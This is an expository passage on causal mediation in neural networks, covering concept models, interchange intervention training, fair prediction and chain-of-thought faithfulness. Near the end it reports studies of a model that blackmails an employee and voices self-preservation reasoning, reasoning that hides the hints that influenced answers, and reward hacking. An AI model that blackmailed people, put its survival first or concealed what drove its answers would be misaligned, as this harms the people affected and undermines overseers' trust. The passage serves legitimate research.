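Here b and w are learned, tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1, and the attention weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1. An absent concept is represented by a vector of zeros, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it still takes up some of the attention weight. If one of two concepts is absent, for example, the other might have a weight of 0.73, which would rise to 1 if we deleted the absent concept.

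Rountree and colleagues add three main losses to the usual task and concept losses. Let h(0) be the output when all the vectors are zero.

- **Sufficiency.** Switch on each active concept alone, starting from h(0), and record the change. Adding these changes to h(0) should give the correct output.
- **Independence.** The separate changes for all concepts should add up to the change from switching them all on together. This loss penalises interaction between concepts.
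- **Necessity.** Replace the vector of an absent concept with one that a separate generative model produces as if the concept were present. The output should not change.

An optional fourth loss penalizes any active concept that accounts for less than an equal share of the effect, to prevent one concept from accounting for all of it.

The losses suit some tasks better than others. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 if there is smoke, heat or both, and h(0) is 0. Sufficiency requires smoke alone to contribute 1, heat alone to contribute 1, and the two contributions to add up to 1 when both are present. This is impossible if each vector stays the same whether or not the other cause is present. The smoke vector could contribute 1 without heat and 0.5 with it, but then it would carry information about heat, which is leakage.

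The necessity loss has a similar problem. In an empty workshop, it penalises the network if switching on the smoke vector raises the predicted probability of an alarm, which is what a smoke variable should do. This matters less where concepts exclude each other, as "left turn" and "right turn" do, because switching on an absent concept then produces a combination that never occurs. Rountree and colleagues used the causal losses only on tasks of that kind.

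### How much of the effect active concepts carry

The main test used a simulated aircraft that follows another. Its controller has four concepts in two opposing pairs: lead or lag pursuit (pointing the nose ahead of the other aircraft or behind it), and climb or dive. One concept in each pair is always active. The second test used a racing game with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right".

Rountree and colleagues measure effects by comparing similar situations that differ in one pair of concepts, such as climbing and diving during lead pursuit. They combine vectors from both situations and measure how the output changes as they switch each vector. In the aircraft task, a concept's score is the average size of the output change when its vector is switched, across comparisons where its own label stays the same. The active share is the percentage of the total score that comes from active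 concepts. It should be close to 100%, because absent concepts should not affect the output. This method applies a form of the interventional effect described earlier to the model's own vectors.

| Task | CCW-Net | Same architecture without the causal losses | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| birds | – | 91.3% | 41.6% |

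CW-Net, the earlier design for the first two tasks, also wraps a fixed network but represents each concept with a single number. Its shares are what we would expect if the effect were spread evenly over all concepts, since two of four are active in the aircraft task and one of three in the game. Yet it recognised the aircraft concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy, compared with 96% and 99% for CCW-Net. Most of CCW-Net's improvement in the shares comes from its architecture. The causal losses added about six points in the aircraft task and two in the game, where the difference is within the variation between training runs.

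On the aircraft task, CCW-Net was about as accurate as CW-Net, with an average squared error of 0.125 against 0.122. In the game, its error was about 28 times that of CW-Net, although both could complete the track. A version with longer vectors removed most of the extra error, but its active share was only 72%.

The bird result needs more caution. The earlier design was an ordinary concept bottleneck, and neither model used the causal losses, so Rountree and colleagues present the result as a comparison of architectures. But they gave the concept loss a weight of 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the bottleneck, and a low weight is a known cause of leakage. They had also trained the underlying network on about 80% of the test images. They used a different measure too, setting one concept at a time to "absent" and recording how much the output changed. A bottleneck with rounded scores would reach 100%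 whenever its concepts were right, because an absent concept would already be at 0.

Further tests on the aircraft used a larger encoder, for which the active share was 97.3%. When 10% of the concept labels in the training data were wrong, the share fell to 71.6%, while accuracy on lead and lag pursuit fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. Missing labels lowered the share much less. With only a tenth of the data labeled, it was 93.3%, a drop within the variation between runs.

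Rountree and colleagues also added a placebo concept, which should carry none of the effect. With the smaller encoder, the causal losses reduced the placebo's share of the effect from 98.2% to 28.2%, which is a large improvement but still far from zero.

A high active share doesn't rule out leakage either. On smoky days, the smoke slot holds 0.97 when there is a fire and 0.93 when there isn't. "Smoke" is active in both cases, but switching between the two scores moves the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8. The measure attributes this change to an active concept, although the change is due to fire. CCW-Net's vectors could leak information in the same way, because the concept labels determine only their lengths. Rountree and colleagues don't report a leakage score.

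They do state that all these effects lie inside the model. Suppose we trained CCW-Net on the workshop where an electrical short causes both the smoke and the alarm. Smoke could carry 100% of the effect on the model's prediction, and the model would still wrongly predict an alarm whenever somebody turned on the fog machine.

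## Training on interventions

Training on records from days with the fog machine on would correct the model that the electrical short misled, because the real alarm usually stays silent on those days, even when the smoke is thick. Besides intervening on the world or the data, researchers can swap activations inside a network while it trains, or limit the effect that passes through a forbidden route. These methods differ in the prior knowledge they require and the guarantees they give.

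### Producing smoke without fire

Of the 1,000 records behind the four rules for one alarm, only 20 show fire without smoke or smoke without fire. Suppose we add records from 1,000 more days. On each new day, we toss one coin to decide whether to light a fire and another to decide whether to fill the room with smoke or clear it. Each combination of fire and smoke then occurs on about 250 of the new days.

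| Rule | Errors in the first 1,000 | Loss, in bits | Errors in all 2,000 | Loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fire | 20 | 0.141 | 520 | 0.827 |
| both | 10 | 0.071 | 260 | 0.463 |
| either | 10 | 0.071 | 260 | 0.463 |

On the original records, the fire rule's loss was 86% lower than that of a predictor that always outputs 0.5, but on the mixed records it is only 17% lower. The ideal learner described earlier preferred the fire rule until it had seen about 3,500 of the original records, but it switches to smoke after about 600 of the mixed ones.

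To train on interventions, we have to know which variables to separate and how to set them without otherwise affecting the alarm. The real alarm supplies the outcomes, so we don't have to know how it works. If it has a heat sensor, some fires will set it off even with the hood on, and the model will learn to use heat. That is fine if we want accurate predictions when the hood is on, but not if we want the model to rely on smoke alone.

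With enough days of every kind, the smoke rule is the only one of the four that minimises the loss. This determines what the model should output but not how it computes it, since very different networks can compute the same function.

### Editing the examples

Lighting fires is expensive, so a researcher might instead erase the smoke from a picture of a fire and label the result "no alarm". That label comes from the researcher's beliefs about the alarm. In the building where heat sets off the alarm in half of all fires, it would be wrong for half of the edited pictures. Editing can also leave traces, and a model might learn that a blurred patch near the ceiling means "no alarm".

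In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared their method with training on edited examples. In one task, each picture was a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer: 0–3 meant the top right, 4–6 the bottom left, and 7–9 the bottom right. The training grids never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and certain digits were also missing from each of the two bottom positions. The test grids contained the missing cases. An ordinary network answered 99.1% of the training grids correctly and none of the test grids.

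Geiger and colleagues made edited grids by copying a random digit from one training grid into a random position in another and working out the new answer from the rule. A 2 from the bottom left could now appear in the top right. Accuracy on the test grids rose to 90.9%. They attribute the remaining errors to the cases missing from the original training grids, which were still rarer than the others after editing.

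In another task, training on edited data did not ensure that the effect passed through the chosen variable. BERT, a pretrained language model, had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer depends on how the verb phrases are related. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". Geiger and colleagues moved verb phrases from one example to another and relabelled the results. After training on these examples, BERT answered perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low for the activations they tested. It had learned the right answers without representing the relation between the verb phrases in those activations.

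### Interchange intervention training

Geiger and colleagues' own method uses the interchange intervention as a training signal:

1. Write down a causal model G that computes the right answer by way of a variable S.
2. Choose a group of activations M to play the role of S.
3. Pick two training inputs, a base b and a source s.
4. Compute G's output on b with S set to its value from s. This is the target.
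5. Run the network on s and save M. Then run it on b with M overwritten by the saved value.
6. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the target, and repeat with other pairs.

With N_θ for the network with weights θ, the loss is:

Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss(G(b; S ← S(s)), N_θ(b; M ← M(s)))

Researchers usually add the ordinary loss for correct answers. Step 6 can make two adjustments to the weights before M, because those weights helped compute both the saved activation and the rest of the run on the base. Training can therefore change what M represents as well as how later layers use it.

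This adds a penalty that the concept bottleneck lacked. The leaky "smoke" slot let fire raise the prediction on smoky days from 0.8 to 0.9. If G computes the alarm from smoke alone, its output is the same for every source with smoke, so the loss penalises the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

### A network that is right for the wrong reason

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. We can think of it as an alarm that needs both smoke and heat. With inputs x₁ (smoke) and x₂ (heat), each 0 or 1, it computes:

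- m₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- m₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
- output = m₁ + m₂ − 1, with an alarm if this is above 0

The output is 0.05 with smoke and heat together and negative otherwise, so the network answers all four inputs correctly. To test the hypothesis that m₁ represents smoke and m₂ represents heat, we run the network on heat alone but copy m₁ from a run on smoke alone. If the hypothesis is right, there should be an alarm, but the output is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05. The network reaches its threshold only because each unit also responds slightly to the other input, and the swap removes some of that extra response.

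Each unit has 16 pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps in total. Six give the wrong answer, so the interchange accuracy is 81.25%. One training step on the swap just described slightly increases the weights and changes the constant from −1 to −0.9488. After this step, the output for that swap is 0.13, and all 32 swaps and the four ordinary inputs give the right answer.

The updated m₁ still depends on heat as well as smoke. It is 0.50 with smoke alone and 0.55 with both. An interchange accuracy of 100% means only that this difference never changes the answer.

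### What zero loss guarantees

If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, G is a causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero. As long as the chosen loss is zero only when two outputs match, the network and G give the same output on every swap, which is the definition of a causal abstraction for that variable.

A network can have the right structure without reaching zero loss, which Geiger and colleagues welcome. The two-input network is an example. After the update, it agrees with G on all 32 swaps. But if we read its outputs as log-odds, an output of 0.13 corresponds to a probability of 53%, and the log loss for that swap is 0.91 bits. A network with finite weights can't reach zero log loss, because that would require complete certainty.

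In practice, researchers rely on interchange accuracy, usually measured on a sample of pairs. High accuracy supports the claim for those pairs but doesn't by itself establish an abstraction, as *PLOT* (2026) notes.

Log loss causes another problem when researchers use the same objective to search for a direction in a network with fixed weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the loss keeps falling as the effect of the swap grows, even beyond the effect of replacing all the activations at that place. The search may therefore find an intervention with a larger effect than the network itself produces there.

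### Results on three tasks

In the digit task, Geiger and colleagues wanted each quarter of an early layer to represent the digit below it. All the networks in the table answered over 99% of the training grids correctly.

| Training | Correct answers, test grids | Correct swaps, training grids | Correct swaps, test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| with a probe for each digit | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
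| with edited grids | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| interchange | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| interchange, with probes | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| interchange, same position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

Training the network so that a simple probe can read each digit from its quarter of the layer did not by itself change the test results (second row). This fits the earlier finding that a network need not use information that a probe can read.

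The last row shows that a network can succeed on the interventions it was trained on but fail on others. In this version, the researchers swapped a digit's activations only with those from the same position in another grid. The network got 99.5% of swaps right on the training grids but only 16.9% on the test grids. Same-position swaps could never put a 2 in the top right, because no training grid had one there. The full method also allowed swaps between positions, which created the missing cases. Much of its advantage over ordinary training therefore probably comes from adding these cases, which the edited grids also did. The full method did only three percentage points better than the edited grids.

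In the second task, a network had to turn a command such as "walk to the small yellow square" into a series of moves on a grid. The test commands differed from the training commands in one of four ways. For example, training included yellow circles and red squares but never a yellow square.

| What was new in the test | Ordinary | Probes | Interchange | Interchange with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
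| combination of colour and shape | 56.0% | 76.9% | 74.1% | 80.4% |
| combination of size and shape | 41.7% | 39.5% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| direction of the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| more than ten moves | 5.7% | 9.1% | 10.2% | 25.8% |

The combined method was best in every row, but it still failed on most commands with a new direction or a longer route. In the third task, which was about sentences, interchange training brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when Geiger and colleagues placed the variable in BERT's sixth layer or later.

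Placing a variable in the first few layers gave worse results. In the digit task, placing the variables in later layers was ineffective. A researcher therefore needs to know the causal model and find a suitable place for each variable, which may take several attempts.

### Predicting blood glucose

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) applied the method to predicting glucose after a meal in people with type 1 diabetes, who have to inject insulin. A small network could make these predictions in an insulin pump. The causal model was a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for some preclinical trials. It has 13 variables, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. Esponera and Cinà built a network with one module per variable, connected the modules in the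 same way as the variables, and swapped modules' activations between simulated patients.

They generated 200 patients for training and validation and tested the network on the simulator's original 30. The table gives the average error in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for glucose levels that typically range from 40 to 400.

| Minutes after breakfast | Interchange training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
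| 30 | 12.0 | 12.9 |
| 45 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| 60 | 22.0 | 23.3 |
| 120 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

Interchange training did slightly better at every time, but the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Esponera and Cinà considered the sample too small for significance tests. Collapsing the simulator's many small time steps into one also created loops between variables, which they broke by removing some terms. Without this change to the simulator, the results were mixed, and a network with smaller modules did worse with interchange training at 45, 60 and 120 minutes.

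Researchers can calculate the loss separately for each variable to find which parts of the causal model the network has captured less well. In the study, these included glucose in the blood and tissues, for which the loss was slightly higher than for most other variables.

### Limiting a forbidden effect

Sometimes a designer cares only that a certain route carries no effect. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, along routes that people consider unfair. The choice of routes depends on the case. A strength test that affects men and women differently may be a fair basis for hiring construction workers but not accountants.

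They fit a model by maximising the likelihood of the data, subject to:

lower limit ≤ estimated effect along the forbidden routes ≤ upper limit

We define this effect by switching the cause on along the forbidden routes and leaving it off along all others. In the section on measuring mediation, the alarm responded to heat as well as smoke. If we forbid every route except the one through smoke, the forbidden effect is the pure direct effect, 0.28. Suppose half the days have fires, and we require this effect to be zero in the predictor. The best-fitting predictor puts the probability of an alarm at about 0.9 on smoky days and 0.03 on clear days, and fire changes these probabilities by less than 0.01.

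The constraint alone doesn't rule out a bypass, because it limits only an average. A predictor would also satisfy it if fire raised the probability by 0.05 in clear air and lowered it by 0.45 in smoke, since 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.

Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on two datasets. On the first, the task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Without the constraint, the direct effect of race multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%.

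In the second, they predicted whether people had a high income, and forbade both the direct effect of gender and its effect through marital status. The constraint reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Leaving out gender did not change accuracy, but it would not have removed the effect through marital status.

The larger loss of accuracy arises partly because the constrained model describes a hypothetical fair world, while new applicants come from the real one, where the forbidden routes have already affected some of their characteristics. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore an applicant's actual values for these characteristics and average over the values that the fair world would produce. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also treats this mismatch as a key difficulty of the approach. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) keeps the same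 view of discrimination but minimises prediction risk instead of maximising likelihood.

The method requires a causal diagram in which the forbidden effect is identifiable, and an estimator that measures it correctly. In a simulation, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately gave the outcome equation the wrong form. The true direct effect was about 3, and they limited the estimated effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitted model appeared to satisfy the limit, but a more robust estimator gave an effect of 3.07. They recommend estimators that remain correct when the outcome equation is wrong, though these still need correct models of other variables.

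If the effect isn't identifiable, they suggest measuring the hidden common cause, limiting the effect along a larger set of routes that includes the forbidden ones, or using bounds on the effect. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the diagram until the effect becomes identifiable, because the resulting model no longer describes the real world.

### Objectives for agents

An agent that learns by maximising a reward may find an unwanted way to earn it. For example, a system that recommends articles can earn more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls users' preferences a "delicate" part of the environment, because they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to specify which preferences would be good.

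One method trains the agent on the reward that an action would bring if the delicate part of the environment developed as it would have under a default action. If a is the action, ā the default, Z the delicate part and U the total reward, the agent maximises the average of U(a, Z(ā)), which equals the pure direct effect of the action plus a constant. Here the forbidden route runs through the mediator Z, so the agent gets credit only for effects that bypass Z.

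In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. The researchers instead calculate every reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change that position.

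Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method removes the agent's incentive to use the forbidden route, but its actions can still have effects through that route. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

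The designer also needs a causal diagram and a way to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can identify the required effect, because an action may change something, such as which users are active, that later affects both the reward and the delicate part. Separating the two effects would require that variable to have its actual value when it affects the reward and its default value when it affects the delicate part, which is possible in a simulator but not in the real world.

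### Links between inputs

Some networks receive both fire and smoke as inputs. An ordinary network has no connection from one input to the other, so changing fire without changing smoke shows only fire's direct effect. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) adds connections between inputs wherever a known causal diagram has an arrow. For the alarm, a small function f would compute smoke from fire.

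Each round of training has two phases. In the first, the connections between inputs stay fixed, and the rest of the network learns from the recorded fire and smoke. In the second, the network receives only the recorded fire, computes smoke as f(fire), and adjusts all its weights to reduce:

prediction loss + λ · Σ (recorded smoke − f(fire))²

After training, a researcher can set the fire input, let the smoke input change in response, and calculate direct and indirect effects. On artificial data with known equations, the average error in the total effects was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the best earlier methods and for a version without the connections. The method also had the lowest average error on three real datasets, though on the lung cancer dataset its lead was far smaller than the variation between runs. For a dataset on cars, Reddy and colleagues drew the causal diagram themselves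 and checked its arrows with GPT-3.5, so the "true" effects for that dataset depend on their diagram.

The method needs the relevant part of the causal diagram and assumes there are no hidden common causes. It leaves the bypass open, because fire still has its own connections to the output and the loss has no term for the size of any effect.

In 2023, Reddy and colleagues described their work as the first to build indirect effects into a network during training to explain them. Rountree and colleagues later presented CCW-Net as the first deep network whose training objective came from mediation analysis. The later claim is consistent with Reddy's method, whose loss contains no mediated effect. Nabi and Shpitser did include such an effect in the fitting procedure, but their models were not deep networks.

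Interchange intervention training comes closest to being an earlier example. The difference between a network's output with M swapped and its ordinary output is the pure indirect effect through M, and the training pushes this effect towards the corresponding effect in the causal model. Rountree and colleagues discuss causal abstraction only as a way to analyse networks after training. Their claim to be first is accurate if it refers to their specific criteria and the interventional effects those criteria are based on, but they were not the first to train a deep network on mediated effects.

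### When the causal model is wrong

In interchange intervention training, the researcher supplies the causal model, as Tomaszewski (2026) points out in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* Esponera and Cinà warn that if this model is wrong, the training will align the network with it anyway. In some uses this doesn't matter. They mention Gupta and colleagues, who trained networks to contain known circuits to test interpretability methods, and for that purpose the circuit need not describe anything in the world.

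The ordinary loss gives some protection against imposing a wrong causal model. If the causal model predicts silence on smoky days when the records show alarms, the network can't satisfy both losses. But the ordinary loss doesn't help us choose between causal models that fit the records equally well. In the workshop with the electrical shorts, for example, we could impose a model in which smoke sets off the alarm and still fit the records.

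Even the name of the imposed variable can be arbitrary. Suppose every training picture shows both flames and smoke or neither. One researcher trains a network with the causal model "smoke sets off the alarm", and another uses "flames set off the alarm". Both models give the same target for every swap, so if the researchers choose the same activations and starting weights, they get the same network. They will report the same interchange accuracy, but one will call the trained variable "smoke" and the other "flames". If they add a picture of flames without smoke, their targets will differ, but they need to know how the real alarm works to tell which target is right.

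## Whether a language model's written reasoning mediates its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This text is a natural candidate for a mediator because people can read it directly, without having to label it first. But a convincing explanation may have little effect on the answer. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it accurately represents the process behind the answer. Faithfulness involves both mediation (whether the text drives the answer) and disclosure (whether the text includes what influenced the answer).

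### The question, the reasoning and the answer

Suppose we tell a model that 30% of households own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, and ask what percentage of all households own at least four. The model writes "24% of 30% is 7.2%" and answers 7.2%. The question affects the reasoning, which may affect the answer. The question can also bypass the reasoning and affect the answer directly, because the model can still read the question when it answers.

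We can separate the two routes by changing 24% to 20% in the reasoning, so that the result there becomes 6%, and leaving the question unchanged. If the model answers 6%, it has used the reasoning, and if it answers 7.2%, it has used the question. Mediation is complete only if, for any fixed reasoning text, changing the question does not change the answer.

The bypass includes calculations that the model doesn't write down. The model's activations at each word of the reasoning depend on the question as well as on the text, and the model can use them when it answers. If they hold an unstated result, that result can affect the answer without passing through the text.

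Apart from the random choice of each word, a language model's answer depends only on the question and the text so far. For a given question, then, no hidden factor can affect both the reasoning and the answer, which removes a common problem with measuring mediation. Text that we insert has the same effect as it would if the model had written it. The difficulty is deciding which texts to compare.

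Complete mediation can also be trivial. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is 7.2%" and the model copies that number, the text carries the entire effect, just as a whole layer does. This is true even if the model worked out the answer before writing anything. Most tests therefore change only part of the text.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several such tests. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and usually wrote three to six sentences of reasoning. In each test, the question stayed the same and the text changed:

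- **Cutting.** They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- **Inserting a mistake.** Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model reworded the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model again continued.
- **Filler.** They replaced all the reasoning with dots.

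Cutting the written reasoning or inserting mistakes into it resembles corrupting an activation. Both interventions estimate how much the answer depends on the reasoning while the question remains available to the model. This estimate is close to a total indirect effect, but a total indirect effect would replace the reasoning with the text the model would have written for a different question.

The table gives results for four of the eight tasks. A score of 0 means the change never affects the answer, and scores closer to 1 mean it affects the answer more often.

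| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Cutting | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning often changed the answer on the logic questions but hardly improved accuracy, so accuracy gains are a poor measure of mediation. It seldom changed the answer on the easy science questions, because the model could answer almost all of them without it. Reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the larger model on seven of the eight tasks.

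A low score doesn't prove that the model ignores the text. If the first sentence determines the answer and the rest check it, cutting the rest has no effect even though the first sentence mediates. A model may also be able to reach the answer either directly from the question or through the text, like the network that predicts an alarm when either of its two units is on. Corrupting the text then doesn't change the answer, although the text might determine it if the question were missing.

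Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so it estimates the effect of the wording alone. If the model had hidden information in its choice of words, rewording should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy stayed about the same. The dots gave the model as much room for unwritten calculation as the reasoning had, but they didn't improve accuracy. Lanham and colleagues warn that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers and may have overlooked other explanations.

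### Models that repair their reasoning

Newer "reasoning models", trained to write long chains of thought, often recover from an inserted mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted correct reasoning at five points, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times from each altered version. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, a majority of the continuations still reached the correct answer on nearly all problems. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

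These models may have reached the right answer by writing more reasoning after the inserted text. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%, and they often prompted expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". If later sentences cancel an insertion, it has little total effect on the answer, so by the mistake test the models would seem to ignore their reasoning even if they use it. To find out whether a model uses the text at all, we would have to stop it from making the correction. Every model had also solved the problems beforehand, so the models may have been able to solve some of them with little reasoning.

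Paraphrasing lowered accuracy in this study, although it was meant to be as harmless as the other benign change, a correct step from another model. The paraphrased versions contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models wrote shorter continuations. "Wait" makes a model go back and check, so a paraphrase that omits it removes one of the causes of the later text, even if the word seems merely stylistic. The drop in accuracy therefore needn't mean that the original wording held a secret code.

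### Resampling single sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid inserting foreign text by letting the model write the alternative itself. To test a sentence S, they keep everything before it and do the following:

1. Generate 100 continuations that begin with S.
2. Generate 100 continuations in which the model writes a new sentence T in place of S.
3. Discard continuations from the second group in which T means much the same as S.
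4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

Their measure of importance is D_KL[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)], where A′ is the answer without S and A is the answer with it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If 80% of continuations with S and 40% of those without it are correct, the importance is 0.55 bits.

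This estimates the sentence's total effect on the answer, including its effect through later sentences. It doesn't measure how much of the question's effect passes through the sentence, because the question never changes.

An older method forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, so the sentence cannot affect the answer through later text. The two methods can rank sentences differently. For example, one problem Bogdan and colleagues studied asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursues the answer 20, counting four for each digit, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose a sentence then proposes converting the number to check. If we force an answer right after that sentence, the model may still say 20, which makes the sentence seem useless, even though the model would do the conversion and correct itself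 if we let it continue.

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to 20 chains of thought from a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. Calculations looked most important under forced answers, while resampling gave higher scores to plans and expressions of doubt. An essential calculation may still score low under resampling, because the plan before it makes the model write the calculation again. The researchers also tried to isolate direct effects between sentences by preventing the model from using a given sentence when it processed later words. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), partly because the two methods measure different effects. Blocking a sentence in this way can also put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself.

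*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared resampled sentences with the kind of edits used in earlier studies. In one test scenario, a model can blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal an affair. Sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt, had little effect on average when the researchers wrote them or took them from another chain of thought. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail completely. A handwritten edit can therefore make reasoning seem less influential than it is, because the model may ignore or quickly override a sentence that doesn't fit.

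Resampling has a similar problem when a removed idea returns later in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer returned. All types of sentence seemed about equally important when they were removed only once, but when the removed content never returned, sentences that planned the blackmail seemed more important than the rest. However, a chain of thought in which a plan never returns probably differs in other ways too, and those differences also contribute to the measured effect.

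Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove and had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations. But their experiment measured only the effect of writing them. If a tendency towards self-preservation affected the answer through the plans or through unwritten activations, removing the sentences would not remove that influence.

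### Mentioning a hint

Many studies of faithfulness instead plant a hint in the question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

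Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Depending on the model, they mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers. By type of hint, the share was lowest for appeals to consistency (35.5%) and next lowest for appeals to a user's opinion (53.9%). Training method predicted the share better than model size did. The figures also depend on what counts as a mention. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a 2025 comparison, found that reasoning models mention such hints considerably more often than other models do.

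These studies measure disclosure. The switch to B shows that the hint has a total effect on the answer, but not which route the effect takes. All four combinations are possible:

| | The text drives the answer | The text has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **It mentions the hint** | The model writes "the professor is probably right", and this sentence leads it to B. | The model mentions the professor but would answer B whatever it wrote. |
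| **It doesn't mention the hint** | The hint leads the model to write a one-sided argument, and the argument leads it to B. | The model takes B directly from the hint, and its argument makes no difference. |

A hint test can distinguish the rows but not the columns. To test the columns, Macar and colleagues gave a model reasoning it had written with a hint, but left the hint out of the question. The pure indirect effect is the change in how often the model gives the hinted answer, compared with when it uses ordinary reasoning. They chose 40 questions on which a hint had worked and, for each, one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They transplanted its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, generating 100 answers each time. The hinted answer became more common as they transplanted more text, usually with no sudden jump. Across the chains of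 thought they collected, "wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

The text can therefore carry a hint's influence without disclosing it. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of the average effect passes through the text, because Macar and colleagues picked texts that had led to the hinted answer. An argument for B would make B more likely even if no hint had prompted it. An unbiased estimate would use all the reasoning the model writes when it sees the hint, including texts that reach other answers.

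A model's answer can also be consistent with its written reasoning without depending on it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests for this by having the model write intermediate results, from which a fixed rule determines the correct decision. Suppose a model writes "smoke: yes, heat: no" and predicts an alarm, as the rule "smoke or heat" requires. It might still have taken its prediction straight from the question. If we change the text to "smoke: no, heat: no" and the model still predicts an alarm, it isn't following the text. The paper therefore requires the decision to match the rule both before and after the change, much as an interchange intervention does.

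### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can change what a model discloses without making it behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The run didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in the forum series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

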